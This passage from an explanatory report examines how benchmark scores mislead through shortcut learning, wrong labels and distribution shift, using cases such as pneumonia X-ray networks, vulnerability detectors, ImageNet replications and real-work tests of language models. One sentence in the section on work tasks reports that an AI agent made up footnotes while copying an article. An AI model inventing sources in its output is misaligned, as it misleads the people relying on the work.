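It has also removed most of the pressure to learn the hard feature. The strength with which training pushes b upwards is the average of 1/(1 + exp(y·s)) over all items, which is 0.5 at the start. Once a is 2.94, this quantity is 0.05 for items where the easy feature is right and 0.95 for the exceptions, so the average is

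0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The pressure has fallen by about four fifths, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of items that are exceptions.

As long as b is smaller than a, the model follows the easy feature whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is then simply the share of items in which the easy feature is right:

| Link between the easy feature and the label | Accuracy if the easy feature decides | Accuracy if the hard feature decides |
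|---|---|---|
| Holds in 95% of items, as in training | 95% | 100% |
| No link (50%) | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed (5%) | 5% | 100% |

With enough training, the hard feature b would overtake the shortcut a, because the exceptions keep adding to the loss. But developers often stop training when validation results stop improving, which may happen before then because a validation set from a random split has the same link. Choosing models by their scores can make things worse. If the best available model using the hard feature were right only 90% of the time, the benchmark would rank it below one using the shortcut.

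### How strong is the preference for simple features?

Researchers call this preference simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues tested it in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class had a 0 and a car, and the other had a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and combinations of networks did the same. The bias is not inevitable, because the 2026 paper also reports a method, based on the strongest components of what a network learns, that finds networks that use the photographs.

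In that experiment both halves were equally reliable. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks can learn a simple feature instead of a more reliable one. On texture images, networks learned from a few coarse patterns, although the many fine patterns predicted the labels better. The paper gives the same explanation as the worked example, that once a network has learned the first feature, little training pressure remains to learn the others.

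How easily a network learns a feature depends partly on the data and partly on the network's design. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of cases. Colour accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the raw images, and the paper argues that networks first learn whatever varies most. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which deeper non-linear networks had a stronger bias towards shortcuts and linear models had none. It also describes evidence that networks tend towards simple functions even before training, when their weights are random.

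Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) gives a more precise account by treating learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule plus the labels it fails to predict. In the worked example, the easy feature leaves about 0.286 bits per item unexplained. If the hard rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description once the dataset reaches about 35,000 items (10,000 / 0.286). More data can therefore eliminate a shortcut only if the shortcut sometimes fails in the dataset, because otherwise the hard rule never saves any bits. Kasetty and colleagues add that more data can also do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

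Simplicity bias can also be useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work linking it to good generalisation. A network that preferred complicated rules would probably do worse on most problems.

Underspecification is the related idea that a dataset may not determine which of several rules a model learns. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues (2022) found that, in many areas of machine learning, models that did equally well in training behaved differently in use. Underspecification implies only that the benchmark score won't show which rule a model learned, while simplicity bias also predicts which rule is likely.

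### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, with no patient in both the training and test sets.

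The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana (AUC is the same as AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5).

The hospital where an X-ray was taken was a strong clue to whether it was labelled as pneumonia. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. It sometimes used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

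This doesn't yet prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test that, the researchers trained a network on each of five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All five sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The column for the hospital alone is not in the paper and is calculated from the rates.

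| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, the higher the network scored on the benchmark. The highest benchmark score came with the lowest score in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the rise on the benchmark, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had pneumonia and the margins of error are around 0.09 either way.

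The score of 0.931 was misleading, but pooling the hospitals was not in itself a mistake. In the original experiment, the network trained on both did slightly better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). Part of the difference in pneumonia rates also came from the labels, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

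### COVID-19 and later studies

DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 with X-ray detectors for COVID-19. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, the detectors could rely on text markers and artefacts at the image edges instead of medically relevant areas. If the COVID-19 images and the other images come from different sources, like the two kinds of mail in the spam example, such features may predict the label without exception, and then nothing in training pushes a network to use the lungs.

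*RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on artificially altering X-rays, lists further cues of this kind: markers specific to a hospital or ward; the patient's age, sex and size; and devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

The gap between hospitals can also be small. A 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describes a study using data from five hospitals in which a model's accuracy fell by only about 1.2% on outside data. In another study, adding artificial lesions to the training images raised the AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. The review concludes that varied training data is crucial, but it covers only six studies and didn't measure the effect in a standard way.

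### Finding security flaws in code

Vulnerability detection is the closest parallel to clone detection. A detector takes a single function and predicts whether it has a security flaw. Most of the large datasets are labelled by software, which finds a commit (a recorded change to a project) that fixed a flaw and labels the earlier version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that VulDeePecker, a neural vulnerability detector, relied on quirks of its dataset, and that a simple linear model of short word sequences did better on the same data.

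Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built a cleaner dataset called PrimeVul. They removed exact copies, applied stricter labelling rules, and split the data by date so that every test function was newer than the training functions. They trained StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code, on PrimeVul and on BigVul, one of the most popular older datasets.

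| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.683 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.031 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.181 |
| Always "vulnerable" | PrimeVul | 0.052 |

The model trained on BigVul did worse on PrimeVul than a detector that labels every function vulnerable. Training on PrimeVul helped, but the model's F1 was still about a quarter of the BigVul score.

### Duplicates, labels or shortcuts?

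PrimeVul differs from BigVul in several ways, so no one can say exactly how much each difference contributed to the fall from 0.683 to 0.031, but it is possible to put some limits on their contributions.

Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%) than in BigVul (4.5%), and that alone lowers F1. But if StarCoder2 had equal precision and recall on BigVul and kept the same error rates on PrimeVul, its F1 would fall only to about 0.61.

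Exact copies can't explain most of the fall either. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had an exact copy in the training set. Even if the model found all of these and would otherwise have missed them, the copies would add only 12.7 points to its recall. Near-copies may add more. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that, across four datasets, 17% to 99% of the items had duplicates.

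Duplicates can matter more in other tasks. In *R+R*, Yadav (2025) retested VulRepair, a model that writes fixes for vulnerable code. Its accuracy fell from 44% to 13% after Yadav removed copies of training items from the test set. By the mixture formula, at least 36% of the original test items must have been copies. VulRepair may have benefited so much from them because a repair model can reproduce a fix it has memorised.

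The labels are a larger problem. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, read 100 BigVul functions labelled "vulnerable" and found that only 39 were. Ding and colleagues cite a figure of 25%. The most common reason for a wrong label is that fixing one function often means changing others. If a programmer fixes a flaw by giving a function an extra parameter, every function that calls it has to change too, and the dataset labels them all as vulnerable.

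*Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites research in which 30% wrong labels cut F1 by more than 20%. Models score highly on BigVul despite its wrong labels, which suggests that those labels follow learnable patterns, as in BigCloneBench. But wrong training labels can't fully explain the low scores on other data, since StarCoder2 had an F1 of only 0.181 after training on PrimeVul, where about 90% of the "vulnerable" labels are correct.

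The evidence for shortcuts is more direct. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. The last column of the table is calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 of always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
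| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is even higher than StarCoder2's 0.683, probably because the two teams prepared the dataset differently. The paper also says that word counts can exploit Devign, but their F1 of 0.62 there is lower than the F1 from always answering "vulnerable". Accuracy is more informative for Devign, where nearly half the functions are labelled vulnerable. Word counts reach 63% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best detector and 52% for always answering "not vulnerable". Word counts are almost useless on DiverseVul.

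As with the word-only model on BigCloneBench, this proves that a shortcut exists but not that other detectors use it. Risse and colleagues say so, although elsewhere they call shortcuts "the only plausible explanation". Studies of individual detectors partly support them. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) found that detectors trained on BigVul had a high F1 but pointed to the wrong lines. In one example, a detector gave great weight to a call to `memcpy`, a common memory-copying function, when the flaw was elsewhere. *UntrustVul* (2025) cites several manual studies in which detectors relied on names, keywords and even punctuation.

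### Can anyone tell from one function?

Risse and colleagues have a more basic objection to these benchmarks. In a sample of 300 functions from three datasets, they found 151 that really were vulnerable, but no one could be certain of this for any of the 151 without seeing other code. For example, one function divides by a number that its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero, but the callers may already prevent this. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them they could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

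A single function can still give some information. A division without a check is more likely to be a flaw than one with a check, and a detector could learn such probabilities legitimately. It is also easy to invent a context in which a function would be dangerous. But if the answer often depends on code the detector can't see, a near-perfect score such as an F1 of 0.96 is suspicious and needs some other explanation.

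### Language models and patched functions

Ding and colleagues proposed a harder test that pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version. A model sees one function at a time and gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. In 2024, GPT-4 classified both functions correctly in 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs, fewer than random guessing would.

Newer models have not done much better. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on PrimeVul through their developers' services. The models got 7% to 18% of the pairs right. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports 8% to 11% for several existing methods built on language models.

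Cichoń and Dmitruk also drew 1,000 pairs from a larger pool and used them to test 68 models, including 61 open ones. Four of the seven commercial and large open models show the pattern:

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
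| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven, mainly because it called most functions vulnerable.

Random guessing would get both functions right in 25% of the pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the pairs that are both wrong from those that are both right. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. But the models weren't answering at random, because 64 of the 68 gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than chance would explain. The answer depended mostly on the text that the two versions share, and the fix seldom changed it.

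If the vulnerable functions in an ordinary benchmark mostly handle memory and the others mostly don't, a model can score well by recognising functions that handle memory. This shortcut fails when the model has to tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

Some of the pairs may be impossible to decide from the function alone, which could also explain the low scores, and nobody measured how well people do on them. However, the models' internal activations did contain some relevant information, since a simple classifier trained on them ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of similar length. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, because it did little better than chance (55%) when the fix had removed code.

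The pairs have their own shortcut. Fixes usually add code, so the vulnerable version is shorter in 87.5% of the pooled pairs. A detector given both versions could do very well by choosing the shorter one, without understanding the code. The language models couldn't do this because they were given only one function at a time.

These scores are weak evidence of how well language models find flaws when they can read a whole program. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested six models on WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites). Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaws 63% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 50%. That study used only four plugins, and neither it nor the study by Cichoń and Dmitruk included the strongest models of late 2026.

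### What if the cue is valid where the model is used?

Calling a cue a shortcut involves a judgement about what the model ought to use. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Some of the cues in these studies are real evidence. For example, a patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases is more likely to have pneumonia, and code that copies memory by hand is riskier than most code. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* notes that age and sex are useful predictors of a heart attack, and a doctor would take them into account.

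If the link between the cue and the label stays the same when the model is used, the benchmark score predicts how often the model will be right. For example, the pneumonia network should have an AUC of about 0.931 on the same mixture of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai.

Even then, the score can overstate how useful the model is. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs to tell that hospital's patients apart. The same network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so neither hospital would get the benefit that 0.931 suggests. Much of the higher figure came from comparing patients in one hospital with patients in the other.

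Zech and colleagues describe how a network could identify a collapsed lung on an X-ray by detecting the chest tube used to treat it. Many X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung show such a tube. A network that relies on it may score well at any hospital that treats these patients before the X-ray, but in an emergency department it could miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

The same reasoning applies to code. A detector that flags every function with risky memory operations could help a security team decide what to read first. It would be much less useful to a programmer checking whether a fix worked, because it would probably flag the function before and after the change.

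## When does a benchmark score predict performance on other data?

Benchmark scores can predict which of several models will do best on other data, even when they overstate how well all of them will do. The strongest evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers built new versions of two well-known test sets. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models that scored highest on the old images mostly still scored highest.

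Whether a benchmark result carries over to other data depends on how people use it. A user who expects a model with 90% accuracy on the benchmark to be right 90% of the time relies on the level of the score. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring model relies on the ranking. A developer who keeps a change because it added two points relies on the improvement carrying over. If two models score 90% and 80% on a benchmark but 60% and 59% elsewhere, the ranking has carried over, but the level hasn't, and the improvement has shrunk from ten points to one.

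### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they chose 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they chose 10,000 photographs from the website Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given object.

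The researchers then tested models from a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equalled about five years of progress.

The models' rankings hardly changed between the two test sets. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both, and the much older AlexNet ranked 64th on both. The best model dropped to third on the new images and the fourth-best rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the original test set, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

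Recht and colleagues summarised the results with two straight lines, in percentage points:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By the first formula, a model that scores 90% on the original CIFAR-10 test set scores 79.4% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% scores 87.9%. Both original scores overstate accuracy on the new test set, but the models keep the same ranking, and the better model's lead grows from 5 points to 8.5.

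### Why did accuracy fall?

Chance can explain a difference of about one point on 10,000 images, but not eleven. Another possible explanation was adaptive overfitting to the old test set. That should have caused the largest drops in the newest models, because their developers had years of results on the same images to learn from. Instead, the more accurate models had smaller drops. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, although they couldn't rule out that reusing the old test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

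To test how much the choice of images matters, Recht et al. (2019) built three versions of their new ImageNet test set from the same candidate images. The versions differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who selected an image as showing the labelled object.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
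| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest-frequency images for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the first version. Average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and last versions, even though the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

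The first version should have been about as hard as the original test set, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) gives a reason why it wasn't. Researchers can only estimate an image's true selection frequency from a limited number of workers, and matching two datasets on these noisy estimates can make their true frequencies differ.

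To see how this happens, suppose that each image is shown to ten workers, who each select clear images 90% of the time and ambiguous ones 50% of the time. A clear image then gets exactly seven votes 5.7% of the time, and an ambiguous one 11.7% of the time. If 80% of the original test images are clear, about 66% of those with seven votes are clear. If only 30% of the Flickr candidates are clear, about 17% of those with seven votes are clear. Replacing seven-vote test images with seven-vote candidates would therefore replace mostly clear images with mostly ambiguous ones.

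The paper attributes much of the fall on ImageNet to this bias. If it is right, the original scores predicted performance on truly similar images better than the drop of 11 to 14 points suggests. The same bias can't easily explain the fall on CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues labelled the images themselves instead of matching workers' votes. The episode is still a reason to be cautious about the level of a score, because careful researchers trying to copy a dataset accidentally made a harder one.

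### Does reusing a test set spoil it?

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a more direct test of adaptive overfitting. Competitors submit predictions repeatedly, and a public ranking shows their scores on one test set. The organisers use a second test set only once, to decide the final ranking. If competitors had tuned their models to the first set, their scores should be lower on the second.

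*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in 112 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This supports the conclusion Recht and colleagues had drawn from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The result is weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the two test sets in a competition usually come from the same data.

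One possible reason reusing a test set does so little harm is that competing models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that ImageNet models' predictions agree far more than their accuracies would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. Suppose two models each get 80% of 10,000 images right. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 32% of the images, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.57 points. If exactly one is right on only 10% of the images, the standard error is 0.32 points. A developer comparing similar models is therefore less likely to choose one because it scored well on this test set by chance.

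All this concerns developers who look at test scores, not models that train on test questions. Even when models do train on test questions, they sometimes score about as well on new data, as the strongest language models did on GSM1k's new arithmetic problems.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores also follow a line under larger shifts, including in satellite images, wildlife photographs and artificial images of objects in different poses. The pattern held across model designs, training settings, amounts of training data and training durations.

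The lines are usually straighter on a different scale. The ImageNet formula can't be right everywhere, since it predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 18% on the original test. Researchers therefore convert each accuracy into a probit, written Φ⁻¹. This is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The line is then

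Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

Two models are enough to draw a rough line for the rebuilt ImageNet. PNASNet, the best model on the original test, went from 82.9% to 72.2%, or from 0.950 to 0.589 in probits. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, or from 0.164 to −0.151. So

u = (0.589 + 0.151) / (0.950 − 0.164) ≈ 0.94
v = −0.151 − 0.94 × 0.164 ≈ −0.305

VGG-19, another network, scored 74.2% on the original test, or 0.650 in probits. The line predicts 0.94 × 0.650 − 0.305 = 0.306 in probits, or 62.0%. VGG-19 actually scored 61.9%.

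| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by the line in points | Predicted by the probit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.2% (used to draw it) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 44.0% (used to draw it) |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 25.3% |

The two lines differ most on Fisher vectors, an older method that scores far below the networks. The line fitted in percentage points misses the method's accuracy on the new data by 5.3 points, while the probit line misses it by 1.2 points.

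How robust the models look on CIFAR-10 also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the best model lost 2.9 and the weakest lost 12.5, so the better models look more robust. But in probits, the seven models whose results Recht and colleagues highlight all lost between 0.42 and 0.47. The same loss in probits is a smaller loss in percentage points when accuracy is near 100%, so the growing lead of the better models may come from the scale rather than from greater robustness. The nearly constant loss in probits is still evidence against adaptive overfitting, which would have made the newer models lose more probits than the older ones.

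### Why would scores lie on a line?

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a line, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

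Applying this to two test sets and eliminating s gives a straight line on the probit scale, with

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)
v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, u is 1 and every classifier's accuracy falls by the same number of probits. This is roughly what happened on CIFAR-10.

Under the model's assumptions, a single number describes each classifier's skill, and the same images are hard for all classifiers. The ranking must then carry over to other data, because a more skilled classifier is better on every image.

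Fitting a line normally requires labelled data from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that instead counts how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. On datasets where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same line, so researchers can estimate u and v from unlabelled data and then predict the new accuracies. The method only works when accuracy follows a line.

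### When does the line fail?

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations on some artificially distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can together be enough to make the correlation negative, so that models with higher benchmark scores tend to do worse on other data. A model may fit a wrong label by giving weight to nuisance features, and this can do little harm until those features change. Sanyal and colleagues add that shortcuts can have the same effect, because they tend to crowd out the features that matter.

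Shortcuts can produce either kind of line. Suppose a shortcut is right for 95% of benchmark items but only 50% of items elsewhere. Suppose also that each model follows the shortcut on some share of the items and uses real ability on the rest, and that this ability works equally well on the benchmark and elsewhere.

| Items on which the model uses the shortcut | Accuracy of its real ability | Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere |
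|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 80% | 87.5% | 65% |
| All | not used | 95% | 50% |
| Half | 70% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Half | 90% | 92.5% | 70% |

The models in the first three rows differ only in how much they use the shortcut, and their scores on other data fall two points for each extra point on the benchmark. Scores on other data rise one point for each extra benchmark point across the second, fourth and fifth rows, where the models use the shortcut equally but differ in real ability.

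Models can therefore produce a rising line even if they all rely on the same shortcut to the same degree, which lowers their scores on other data but leaves their ranking unchanged. A dataset with a rising line is also poorly suited to testing methods for avoiding shortcuts. If the models with the highest benchmark scores always do best after the shift, a method that gives up some benchmark accuracy to avoid a shortcut will look like a mistake.

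The five pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues show the reversed relation in real data. The higher a network's AUC on its own two hospitals, the lower its AUC in Indiana. But the Indiana scores are uncertain, and each network had its own mix of test patients, so this isn't quite the same as comparing five models on one benchmark.

### Do benchmarks predict how language models do at work?

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results, and results on harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's general capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

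The two models were much further apart on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the results against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard on any task.

A month earlier, the index had been a better predictor of performance on work tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and both averaged 65% on the work tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

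Comparing the two reports also tests whether improvements carry over. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on another index of many benchmarks. Its average on Epoch AI's tasks was still 65%, while Anthropic's rose from 65% to 82% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. This comparison is valid only if the tasks and grading stayed the same, but at least some of the tasks change over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing tasks that models have mastered also lowers the average, so these scores understate what models can do at work.

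A single index can hide differences between models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on mathematics benchmarks but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Two models with the same average can therefore perform very differently on a job that needs more of one skill than the other. Rankings carry over in the model of Recht and colleagues because it assumes a single skill, and that assumption fails here.

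Different collections of work tasks can also favour different models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, although it was weak at software engineering. The two models were in the opposite order on Epoch AI's tasks, so neither collection can represent work in general.

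The level of a score can mislead even when a benchmark imitates real jobs. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of job tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a researcher there gave AI agents three tasks from his own job and found none of the results good enough to use. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that he would have preferred to rewrite from scratch, even after he had given it about forty comments. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article to another website but made up the footnotes. This is a weak test of GDPval, because he deliberately chose difficult tasks and the GDPval score is for GPT-5.2, not for those agents. But the results fit his explanation that benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough to grade quickly,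 while ordinary work often isn't.

Benchmarks may be better at tracking broad progress than at separating two leading models. In a February 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that progress on benchmarks of economically valuable tasks will correlate with economic usefulness, but warned that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. They based this forecast on examining the benchmarks. A study comparing many models' benchmark scores with independent grades for their work would be stronger evidence.

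### Do the three claims hold for clone detectors?

A model scores about the same on new data as on a benchmark when the new data come from the same process as the test data, or happen to be equally hard for the model. New code rarely meets either condition for clone detectors. The three detectors that Kitsios and colleagues trained on BigCloneBench fell to chance level on pairs from Stack Overflow.

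A ranking can hold under much larger changes. The new data may be harder, as long as they are harder for all the models in a similar way and the original differences are too large to be due to chance. Results on BCB-F, the version of BigCloneBench that tests detectors on unseen functionalities, give this claim some support. In eight of the ten possible pairs among its five detectors, the detector with the higher F1 on the ordinary benchmark was also more accurate on unseen functionalities. One pair was in the opposite order and one was tied.

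That is weak evidence, because the ordinary F1 scores were all between 0.93 and 0.974, and five detectors are too few to establish a linear relationship. The three best detectors had also been trained on large amounts of other code, which could have helped them on both tests. In the experiment by Pinku and colleagues, the ranking of three detectors reversed on a new dataset, although their original scores were very close.

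BigCloneBench scores may also fail to predict performance on other data because the benchmark has known shortcuts, and detectors differ in how much they depend on them. This is why the word-only model of Yu and colleagues could match ASTNN on BigCloneBench but not on OJClone. The labels are also a problem, because a detector that learned the strict definition of a clone would score lower on the benchmark as it got better at the task.

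An improvement on a benchmark carries over to other data when the change that produced it also works on that data. When Yu and colleagues trained FA-AST on code with hidden names, it lost 2 points of F1 on the original BigCloneBench but gained 16 on the version with hidden names. Some of that gain came from training on the same kind of code as the test. Still, a developer who looked only at the original BigCloneBench score would have kept the original detector, which did well on only one of the two versions.

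## How can a dataset be checked for flaws that inflate scores?

Researchers can check a dataset for shortcuts and wrong labels before trusting any model's score on it. They can test how well a model does with part of the input withheld, recheck a sample of the labels, train a classifier to recognise which dataset an item came from, or remove the items that weak models solve. They should remove duplicates first, because a model can do well on part of an input if it has memorised a copy of the whole. A dataset can pass any one of these checks and still have serious flaws.

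### Withholding part of the input

If a task needs two pieces of information, a model that gets only one of them should do badly. A partial-input baseline tests this. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) lists the steps: choose which part of the input to keep, train a new model on only that part of each training item, and score it on the same part of each test item. If the model does much better than always giving the most common answer, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

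The method became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave a simple word-based classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, a popular dataset of about 570,000 pairs. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. On a later dataset, MultiNLI, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

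The shortcut came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. They read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They contradicted captions with words like "nobody" and "sleeping", wrote true statements with vague words like "outdoors", and wrote neutral ones by adding a purpose. The example in their instructions may have encouraged this, since its true hypothesis described animals outdoors and its neutral one described puppies running "to catch a stick".

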